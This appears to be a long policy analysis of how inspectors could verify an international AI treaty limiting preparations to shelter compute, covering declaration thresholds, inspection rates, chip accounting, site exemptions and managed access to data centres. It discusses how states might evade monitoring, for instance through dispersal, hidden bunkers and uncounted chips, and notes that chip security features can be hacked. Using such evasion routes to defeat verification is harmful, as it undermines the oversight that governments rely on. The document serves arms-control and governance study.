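A chemical plant's obligations depend on what it makes. An AI treaty that copied this rule and covered only working data centres would miss most preparations, such as empty halls and stockpiled chips. States would need to declare any site that crossed any one of several thresholds. With figures invented for illustration, these might be 1,000 H100-equivalents, running or in storage; 5 megawatts of electricity supply beyond the site's normal use; or 2,000 square metres of finished floor space that is underground or heavily reinforced.

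"Finished" would mean fitted out for heavy electrical equipment, which would exclude ordinary mines and car parks. But excavation takes much of the time, and a state could dig a cavern and leave it unfitted to stay below the threshold. States should therefore also have to give notice of planned construction. The IAEA's modified Code 3.1 is a better model than the Chemical Weapons Convention because it requires notice when a state decides to build. If a protected hall takes 24 months to build, other governments would get up to two years' warning. The rule would also cover metro stations and grain stores, so negotiators would have to set the minimum size high enough to keep the number of reports manageable.

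A power threshold meant to catch sites of a fixed computing capacity would have to fall each year, because chips are becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a site using 5 megawatts could do about ten times as much computing after five years (1.6^5 ≈ 10.5).

States could also split their compute into sites just below the threshold. The draft treaty deals with this by counting chips as one cluster if they share a location, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second or work together on a task. It requires states to declare clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A limit on bunkers could use a much higher threshold, because a large bunker would hold far more than 16 chips. A limit on dispersal would need a threshold closer to the draft's and would be much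 harder for inspectors to enforce.

### Questions about other places

Suppose satellite images show heaps of rock beside a site that a government has declared to be a document archive, and suppliers' records show that the owner has bought chillers for 50 megawatts of heat. Paper needs little cooling, so the inspectorate asks for an explanation and, if it is unconvincing, visits the next day. Inspectors look for cable ducts, chilled-water pipes and space for electrical equipment. If they find these features, they don't need to decide whether the owner planned to install AI chips, because the treaty limits the features themselves.

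The draft treaty models its challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, with a much faster timetable. The host must grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another party may watch the site and inspect departing vehicles. But each inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory, which an accused state cannot do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The faster timetable would therefore help little with inspecting the two countries that matter most.

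The Additional Protocol has a better rule because IAEA staff can decide for themselves that a question needs a visit. But its ban on "mechanistic" or "systematic" checking would get in the way. An AI treaty should let inspectors systematically check a defined class of sites, such as aluminium smelters and other heavy users of electricity.

### What flights would add

Observation flights would reveal large excavations, new transmission lines and rows of generators, but the two leading powers can already see most of this on their own. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can use satellites and intelligence to learn broadly how a rival is investing in compute and power.

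Flights would be more useful for checking whether a declared site was idle. At the Open Skies resolution limit of 50 centimetres, an infrared scanner should show which of a building's rooftop chillers are running. A large site with cold chillers might be a prepared secondary site, or its owner might be waiting for chips. The image would give inspectors a reason to ask which, and both governments would have the same image.

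### The route that is easiest to hide

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that a regime is roughly as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part is, because a cheating state will choose the method least likely to expose it. For preparations, this argument applies to each complete way of protecting compute rather than to individual items. A state that wants a bunker for AI compute needs a hall, power, cooling and chips, so inspectors can expose the project by finding any one of them.

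Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of finding a hidden hall, 60 per cent for its power supply, 20 per cent for stored cooling and 30 per cent for a chip stockpile. If these chances are independent, the probability of missing all four is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 4 per cent, so inspectors would very likely discover the bunker.

Dispersal leaves inspectors less to find. If they have a 20 per cent chance of detecting the small sites, a 30 per cent chance of detecting the chips and a 5 per cent chance of detecting the software, the probability that they miss all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95, or 53 per cent. A state that knew these figures would choose dispersal, and the regime would have only a 47 per cent chance of catching it.

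Better detection of bunkers would not change that. If inspectors instead raised their chance of finding the chip stockpile from 30 to 80 per cent, they would catch dispersal about 85 per cent of the time. Chip accounting is the most valuable improvement because every route needs chips, unless the state plans to take its chips from declared data centres at the last moment.

### Would inspectors arrive in time?

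Suppose inspectors visit a site at random moments, r times a year on average. If a period of T years is divided into n short intervals, the chance of no visit in one interval is about 1 − rT/n. The chance of no visit in the whole period is that number multiplied by itself n times, which approaches exp(−rT) as the intervals get shorter. Therefore

chance of at least one visit = 1 − exp(−rT).

With a breakout time of six months, T is 0.5. In a state with 1,000 sites, the chemical inspection cap allows inspectors to visit about 2 per cent of sites a year, so r is 0.02 and the chance of a visit to a given site before breakout is about 1 per cent. With two visits a year to each site, the chance is about 63 per cent. If inspectors recognised a violation on only half their visits, the effective rate would drop to one visit a year and the chance of detection would be 39 per cent.

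When inspections are random, an owner who was inspected yesterday cannot assume that inspectors will stay away tomorrow. A strict yearly maximum removes this advantage. For example, the most closely watched chemical plants may receive up to two routine inspections a year, so after the second, the owner knows that no more will follow until the next year.

A visit helps only if it leaves the other parties enough time to respond. If they need four months, as in the earlier example, the visit must come in the first two months of a six-month breakout. The formula should therefore use the breakout time minus the response time.

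| Breakout time | Time left for detection | Chance at 0.02 visits a year | Chance at 2 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 months | 23 months | 4% | 98% |
| 21 months | 17 months | 3% | 94% |
| 12 months | 8 months | 1% | 74% |
| 6 months | 2 months | 0.3% | 28% |
| 3 months | None | 0 | 0 |

For a six-month breakout, inspectors would need about 14 visits a year to have a 90 per cent chance of a timely one.

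Inspectors have more time to find the preparations than to catch the breakout. An empty hall may stand unused for three years. With two visits a year, inspectors would almost certainly see it in that time, but at the 2 per cent rate their chance would be only about 6 per cent. This extra time is the best practical argument for limiting preparations instead of waiting for a state to move its chips.

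A tip-off lets inspectors go straight to the right place. Suppose half of all six-month breakouts produced a reliable early tip from a satellite, a supplier or an employee, and inspectors could act within days. With two random visits a year, the chance of timely detection would then rise from 28 to about 64 per cent. The draft treaty tries to encourage tips by banning retaliation against whistleblowers and offering them asylum. These protections would help least in a country whose citizens could not safely contact foreigners.

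Continuous monitoring shortens the delay even more. Cameras and seals at a declared data centre could reveal within hours that someone was removing the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras in case inspectors visit too rarely to notice this. Cameras would be especially valuable against the final step of a breakout, when a state that has prepared everything else removes the chips from its exposed sites. But they can monitor only the places where a government has agreed to install them.

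The time available for a response may also shrink while a treaty is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development during which both countries' stocks of compute keep growing. In the model, a country that is six months behind when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumes work immediately, but only 5.7 months if it does so two years later. Monitoring remains worth its cost to both sides for about 19 months, or 32 if the cost halves. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, and the model covers secret AI development, not shelters. But a shelter matters mainly because it would protect such work, so an inspection rate that was adequate when governments signed the treaty might be too low a few years later.

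### Can anyone count the chips?

Inspectors could account for chips much as they account for thiodiglycol or uranium:

chips that should be present = opening stock + deliveries − exports − certified destruction.

Suppose a state starts with 2 million chips, receives 600,000 and destroys 50,000 under supervision. Its declared sites should hold 2.55 million. If inspectors find only 2.5 million, the missing 50,000 would be enough for ten scattered sites of 5,000 chips each. But careless record-keeping could easily explain a shortfall of only 2 per cent, so the accounts would have to be very accurate to support a limit on stockpiles.

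An accurate list of chips is at least possible, because chips are separate objects and can carry serial numbers. Inspectors don't need to see every chip. If 1 per cent of the chips on a list were missing, a random sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The draft treaty requires a register of serial numbers where they exist, updated every 90 days, and 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips. It also counts broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction, so that a government can't write off good chips as scrap.

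Inspectors can use sampling to check whether the listed chips are present, but not whether the list is complete. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that border guards can detect radioactive material but have no comparable way to detect AI chips. A chip in a crate gives off no heat and draws no power. It may be possible to estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to a network of servers, but this wouldn't work for chips that are switched off. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

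The reply to this objection is that chips are easiest to count where they are made. Belfield (2024) observes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use item that nuclear suppliers control has six to 59 manufacturers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a declared site, a state could build a secret stockpile from new production only by diverting chips along the way.

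The politics of chip production complicate this solution. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims and which could not easily sign a treaty as a state. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States, and the draft treaty cites this as a precedent. China also makes its own AI chips, and Ansari warns that production may not stay so concentrated. If it spreads, inspectors will have to watch more factories, some in countries with a motive to conceal their output.

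Older chips are a harder problem because nobody tracked them centrally when they were sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have not traced 4.5 million leading chips to a particular company. About 1.1 million of these are attributed to China and 3.4 million to other owners. Even where researchers know the owner, they may not know which building holds the chips. According to the draft treaty, smugglers have taken an estimated 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. A government could unknowingly fail to report chips that its companies bought illegally.

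The draft would bring existing chips under control in stages, starting with clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, then those above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters would take up to two years. Governments would compare owners' reports with sales records and could pay owners to hand over chips. The early deadlines look optimistic, given that states had 180 days to make their first declarations under the Additional Protocol, and even then South Korea reported experiments that its government said it had not known about.

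Some chips would probably remain uncounted, and negotiators would have to allow for them, perhaps by estimating the largest plausible hidden stock and calculating breakout time as if the state had it. If that stock were 300,000 chips, a cap on declared stockpiles would add little protection in the early years, and the treaty would have to rely on limits on halls and power. The danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total, so it is only partly reassuring that new chips will gradually outnumber old ones.

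### How current proposals use the precedents

Most published proposals for AI treaties borrow from nuclear or chemical arms control, but mainly to restrict what people do with chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for training runs above an agreed size, drawing on the IAEA, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls. Belfield would create an international agency to monitor AI regulation and would let only compliant states import the best chips. Both proposals include registries that would help inspectors find stockpiles, but their purpose is to prevent unauthorised training.

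Scher and Thiergart come somewhat closer, because locating compute is one of their three main goals. Governments would report where their AI chips are, and inspectors would check a random sample. They also want governments to move chips into fewer places, which would be easier to watch. But they do not propose a limit on empty halls or spare cooling.

The draft treaty goes furthest towards limiting preparations. It effectively limits dispersal by requiring states to gather their chips in declared facilities, forbidding them from spreading chips over so many places that monitoring becomes impractical, and letting the treaty's technical body demand further consolidation. Its commentary cites breakout as one reason, since consolidated chips are easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found such a consolidation rule only in the draft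 treaty, although six of the eight included challenge inspections.

The draft does little to prevent hardening. Article V requires declared facilities to be open to inspection but doesn't require them to be above ground. The technical body must approve each transfer of chips, so it could refuse a move into a bunker. But the state could first dig the bunker, connect the power and store the cooling equipment, because the chip register covers none of these. For the draft to limit preparations, negotiators would have to add the other thresholds and the notice of construction.

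Ansari reviews 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rates how ready each is for use. Physical inspection is ready now, although it takes many staff and cannot be continuous. Registries of chips could follow soon. Devices on the chip that count its calculations would need an estimated 18 months to four years of development, and another four years to become widespread. Ansari concludes that the methods most needed for treaties are the least mature. Harack and colleagues similarly think that rules about what data centres compute cannot be verified today, and that making them verifiable would take about five years of serious work.

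These conclusions are less discouraging for a limit on preparations, which could start with existing methods. The immature methods mostly establish what a chip is calculating, and inspectors don't need to know that to measure a hall, read a transformer's rating or count crates. The hard part would be getting access to the right places and persuading governments to tell one another where they are.

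### The target-list objection

A declaration of every large AI site, with its coordinates and power supply, would give an attacker a list of targets. Harack and colleagues call this kind of problem the transparency-security trade-off, in which the openness needed to prove compliance also makes a state less secure. Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman suggesting that this trade-off is one reason arms control is rare. Gan's own model counts only the resources that monitoring consumes and leaves out the loss of security, so monitoring may have greater drawbacks for governments than the model assumes.

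When a government fears that declaring its sites would help an attacker, the usual reply for most treaties is that inspectors will keep the information safe. A limit on protecting AI compute allows a more direct reply, because the agreement exists to keep each side's compute vulnerable to the other. A government that refused to reveal its sites for fear of attack would be rejecting the treaty's purpose and not just its verification. Rivals would learn little from the list about the very largest data centres, which are hard to hide and often publicly reported, but far more about smaller sites, many of which they may not have found.

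This reply works only between rivals who have both accepted exposure. The UAE might tolerate the United States and China knowing about its data centres, but not Iran. Declarations should therefore go only to the parties that need them, unlike Open Skies pictures, which any member could request. The 1991 START treaty, which the draft treaty cites, is a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic nuclear arms under a classified agreement. They accepted that risk for their most important weapons, but many of those weapons were in hardened silos or on submarines, and data centres would have no such protection.

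Under the draft, a party may, as a last resort, sabotage or attack facilities if it has credible evidence that they are being used to develop superintelligence in breach of the treaty, and the other parties should not retaliate if the attack is proportionate. A false accusation could therefore expose a government's declared sites to attack. A government might accept this clause in calm conditions and regret it in a crisis, when its rivals would already have the list of its sites. Negotiators could reduce the risk by having governments declare each site's location and size, while leaving details such as the layout of the cooling system for inspectors to check in person. They could not eliminate the risk, because an attacker needs little more than the coordinates to target a site with a missile.

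### Sites the leading powers would exempt

The United States excluded places of direct national security significance from its nuclear protocol, and both it and China would probably seek a similar exclusion for AI. An exemption for military data centres would leave a large gap, because a state could put its bunker, spare transformers and stockpile inside one military base. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities for this reason. That would be easier to arrange before armed forces come to depend on AI.

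If some exempt sites are unavoidable, the treaty could cap how much compute they hold. Inspectors would count chips entering and leaving without seeing what happened inside, and outside observers could watch the power lines and any digging. If each side could keep 50,000 chips at these sites, the other would plan as if all 50,000 were already protected and judge only whether that was too few to change the balance between them. Inspectors would still have to trust that no chips entered through an unwatched gate, and neither government could verify limits on empty halls or stored equipment inside these sites.

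## Can inspectors enter AI data centres without learning secrets?

A government that exempts a sensitive site from inspection protects the site's secrets but prevents the other side from checking it. The usual alternative is managed access, in which inspectors enter the site and negotiate with the host over what they may see. Few owners of AI data centres would admit inspectors without managed access, because the computers hold their models and their customers' data.

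### What a host may cover

The Chemical Weapons Convention's most detailed rules on managed access are for challenge inspections. When the inspectors arrive, the host briefs them and may point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. The inspectors then write a plan, and the host may suggest changes at any stage. The two sides negotiate how far the inspectors may go in each building, which tests they will run and which the host will run for them.

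The host may remove papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, log off computers and switch off instruments that show data. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains listed chemicals or their breakdown products, so that inspectors do not learn the recipe for a new drug. In exceptional cases, it may allow only individual inspectors into part of a site.

A host with many similar rooms may also ask inspectors to choose some of them at random. Suppose it has 40 rooms and has hidden something in four. If the inspectors pick ten, they have about a 70 per cent chance of entering at least one of the four, and if they pick 20 the chance is about 95 per cent. This works only if the host cannot move things between rooms after the inspectors choose.

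In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covered or closed is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The host may protect national security and respect its constitution's rules on property and searches, but may not use either to conceal a violation. The inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that work and discard any irrelevant material.

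Managed access also applies to some routine inspections. At plants in the fourth class, the host may manage access even to the equipment the inspectors came to see. For a Schedule 2 site, the government and the OPCW normally conclude a facility agreement within 90 days of the first visit. The agreement settles the procedures in advance. Similar agreements for data centres would prevent arguments about covers during a visit that lasts only a day or two.

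The Additional Protocol covers managed access in one short article, Article 7 (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). A state may request managed access to stop the spread of information that would help others build weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The article lists no techniques, but the arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from obtaining "credible assurance" that the location holds no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

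Article 7 sets a stricter test than the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the arrangements must leave the IAEA able to reach an answer. Under the Convention, a host that makes every reasonable effort to remove the suspicion may have met its duty even if it fails. An AI treaty could combine the two by listing the ways a host may cover sensitive items, as the Convention does, and requiring that inspectors can still establish whether the site meets the limit.

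### How American law narrows access

The United States has written its own limits on inspections into the laws that implement both treaties. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, chemical inspections do not extend to financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data unless the Convention requires it. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors, but employees of the agencies that enforce environmental and workplace safety law may not, presumably so that companies don't have to fear fines for unrelated offences. Nobody may send samples to a laboratory abroad.

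If an owner refuses a challenge inspection, the U.S. government must obtain a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The U.S. Code requires the warrant to specify any computers that inspectors may examine or seize. The Code also lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security, although the Convention gives a challenged state no right to refuse. Other governments could cite this exception to justify their own refusals.

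Under the U.S. Code, an owner may withhold consent to an IAEA visit "for any reason or no reason". The government can then seek an administrative warrant. It must show either that it has specific evidence that a report was wrong or incomplete, or that it chose the site under a reasonable general plan with neutral criteria. A random draw of AI data centres could probably meet the second test without any evidence of wrongdoing. The civil penalty for obstructing a visit is at most $25,000 a day, which would hardly deter the owner of a large data centre.

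American officials must accompany IAEA inspectors at all times, and the U.S. Code bars inspectors who come from countries that Washington lists as sponsors of terrorism. Under the Code's *Protection of certain information* section, the national security exclusion in the American protocol can extend to Defense and Energy Department sites. The Energy Department runs some of the country's largest supercomputers, so similar wording in an AI law could exempt a lot of compute.

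The exclusions for research and commercial data are less of an obstacle, because they do not apply to information the treaty requires. Negotiators would therefore need to name chip counts, power readings and equipment ratings in the treaty.

### When the computers are the evidence

The chemical weapons inspection rules allow a host to cover its computers. This does little to hinder inspectors at a chemical plant, who are looking for a nerve agent and can manage without seeing the screens. In an AI data centre, however, inspectors come to examine the computers themselves. A host that covered every rack could conceal how many chips it had. If it shut the computers down, inspectors could no longer use a meter to measure the hall's normal power use.

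The risk of exposing secrets depends on what the treaty limits. Inspectors checking what the chips compute need evidence about models, training data and code, which are the owner's most valuable secrets. A limit on preparations requires only physical evidence of how much equipment a site has and how quickly the owner could add more, so the host could keep all its files closed.

| What inspectors check | What they need to see | What the host could cover |
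|---|---|---|
| Racks | Number of racks, and the number and model of chips in a sample | Screens, customers' names, cables between racks |
| Power and cooling | Equipment ratings and total load | Minute-by-minute changes in load |
| Building | Floor area, reinforcement, pipes and cable ducts | Alarms and locks |
| Stored equipment | Number and type of items | Prices, contracts and customers' names |

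### A visit to a half-empty hall

Suppose a treaty allows a reinforced hall to hold up to 4,000 chips and have up to 5 megawatts of usable power, and forbids power or cooling connections in unused floor space. These limits and the figures that follow are invented. A company declares a hall with the full 4,000 chips, in 125 racks of 32. Half the floor is empty, and the company says it was cheaper to build one large roof than to extend a small one later.

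The inspectors ask how many chips the hall holds, how much power it could supply, whether anyone has fitted out the empty half and what is in the storeroom. Before the inspectors enter, staff leave the computers running but switch off the screens, remove papers and cover customers' names. They also cover the network cables, whose layout might reveal how the company trains its models.

Inspectors can count the 125 racks in a few minutes. They then choose 12 at random, and staff open them so that the inspectors can count the chips. If the company had packed extra chips into 25 of the racks, the inspectors would have about a 94 per cent chance of opening at least one of those 25. They also need each chip's model and serial number, because one new chip may do the work of several older ones. Staff can show the inspectors these details without revealing what the chip is computing.

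A meter on the main cable reads 4 megawatts, which fits 4,000 chips that each use about a kilowatt, including their share of the cooling. If the meter is accurate to within 5 per cent, another 200 chips could be running undetected. Chips that were switched off would not register, so the power reading cannot replace the count.

The hall has three transformers rated at 2.5 megawatts each, for a total of 7.5. The company says the third is a backup, which is a normal precaution. The inspectors could put a numbered seal on the backup's switch, as the IAEA does with nuclear equipment. In a power failure, the company would break the seal and report it. The seal would not stop the company from using all three transformers, but an unreported break would be evidence of a violation.

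In the empty half, the inspectors look for cable ducts and chilled-water pipes and find none. They could easily miss a capped pipe behind a wall panel. The IAEA reduces this risk in nuclear plants by checking their design on site during construction, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests similar checks for hidden rooms in data centres. A treaty could require these checks for every reinforced hall.

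The storeroom contains a covered stack of crates that the company says belongs to a customer. The inspectors measure the stack at 12 cubic metres. If a packed server with eight chips takes up half a cubic metre, the stack could hold at most 24 servers, or 192 chips. The inspectors could leave it covered if the treaty allowed that much uncertainty. But even one stored chip would take the hall over its limit, so the inspectors choose a few crates and ask the company to open them with the customer's name hidden.

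By the end of the day, the inspectors have good evidence that the hall is close to its declared size and that the empty half is not ready for chips. They still do not know whether the company has pipes, chillers and more racks in a warehouse elsewhere. A larger concern is that the company has already built twice the floor area it uses. To preserve a long breakout time, negotiators would have to cap empty reinforced floor space as well as the connections in it.

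### Checking what the chips compute

Governments might also want to restrict what AI developers train or run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, from July 2025, describes six layers of verification for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. In principle, each layer alone could establish that declared work was real and followed the rules, that declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there were no large hidden data centres.

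| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Chips run only approved system software and sign records of their work | Parts exist but are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Full version needs redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power, heat or electromagnetic signals, and trusted computers check them against declared work | Technical problems unsolved |
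| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially, with protection and rewards | Usable soon, reliability unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable soon, reliability unclear |
| Intelligence | States use spies, intercepted communications and hacking | In use for other purposes, reliability unclear |

Sensors alone cannot show that a developer trained the model it declared. The developer would also hand over records of the training run, and trusted computers would rerun randomly chosen parts of it to check whether the results matched. The inspectors would supply and operate these computers, while the host would guard the room and control everything that left it. The computers could then use a great deal of secret information while little more than a verdict left the room.

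Inspectors could use fixed software for these tests, but its designers would have to foresee every way of cheating. Human auditors could adapt their questions but would remember what they saw. AI auditors could also adapt, and the two sides could erase the AI auditors' memories afterwards. In 2025 it was unclear when AI agents would be reliable enough for this.

Chip features would give the clearest view of a computation, but the inspecting state would have to trust chips that a rival may have designed, made or modified. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the protections of an Intel security component certified to a high standard. Flaws in a chip's design are usually permanent, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid the cost of new chips, but precise checks might need one device per chip.

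Verification layers that rely on people need no new hardware and work best when many people would have to keep a secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. These numbers could fall as AI does more of the work. Technicians and construction workers would still be potential witnesses, so these layers would remain useful for longer in checking preparations than in checking computation.

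Some of the technology has been tested in practice. The UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, on a pilot that used chip security features to run confidential safety evaluations. Because the partners were cooperating, the pilot is weak evidence of how the method would work with a government determined to cheat. Ansari reported in April 2026 that software had distinguished AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power use and network traffic. Nobody had systematically tested the software against operators who disguised their work.

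Ansari also found no published error rates for detecting training from power use alone, and no working prototype of a secure on-chip device for counting calculations. H100s already have counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and an owner could tamper with them. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposed linking chips' security reports to tamper-evident cameras and access logs, so that outsiders could verify the state of a whole data centre. That would need further research and common standards.

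### Do counts and power readings reveal too much?

Even the simpler measurements can expose secrets. The number and model of a company's chips indicate how large a model it could train, and a competitor could use the company's power readings to work out when a training run began. If the customer is a military agency, a sudden rise in load might reveal an urgent project. The classification software that Ansari describes increases this risk, because a rival could use its output to learn whether the owner is training a model or doing other work.

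*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats declarations of who owns chips as less sensitive than declarations of what the chips do, since a competitor cannot copy a model from a chip count. It also suggests that states could use deterrence and shielding to reduce the risk of attack on declared sites. A limit on hardening would ban much of that shielding, so governments would have more reason to worry about what they disclosed.

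States could report ranges instead of exact figures, as they do for Schedule 3 chemicals. Most of those ranges are wide, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so a competitor learns a plant's approximate output but not how busy it was. Ranges are much less useful for a cap, because a country that declared 40 sites with between 1,000 and 10,000 chips each could have anywhere from 40,000 to 400,000 chips in total.

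States could instead give exact figures to an inspectorate and ranges to each other. This would require trust in the inspectorate's staff. OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the Director-General must discipline those who break them. But the OPCW accepts no liability for leaks by its staff, so AI companies might demand an insurance fund to cover leaks before they admitted inspectors.

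The other answer is to use instruments that both sides have checked. A power meter from a rival government might contain a hidden transmitter or a device for sabotage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that both sides use simple, open designs and that the host be free to scan the devices and take apart a random sample. If inspectors brought ten meters, three of them containing transmitters, and the host dismantled five at random, it would have about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one transmitter. Inspectors would need protection too, such as enclosures that show whether the host has tampered with a meter after installation.

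To verify a limit on preparations, the meter could sit on the hall's main cable, well away from the chips, and report only the highest load each month. This would hide when a training run began, but it could delay detection of a breakout by several weeks. The two sides could program the meter to send an immediate alert if the load crossed an agreed limit. A similar meter at an exposed data centre could send an alert if the load suddenly collapsed, since the owner might be moving the chips out.
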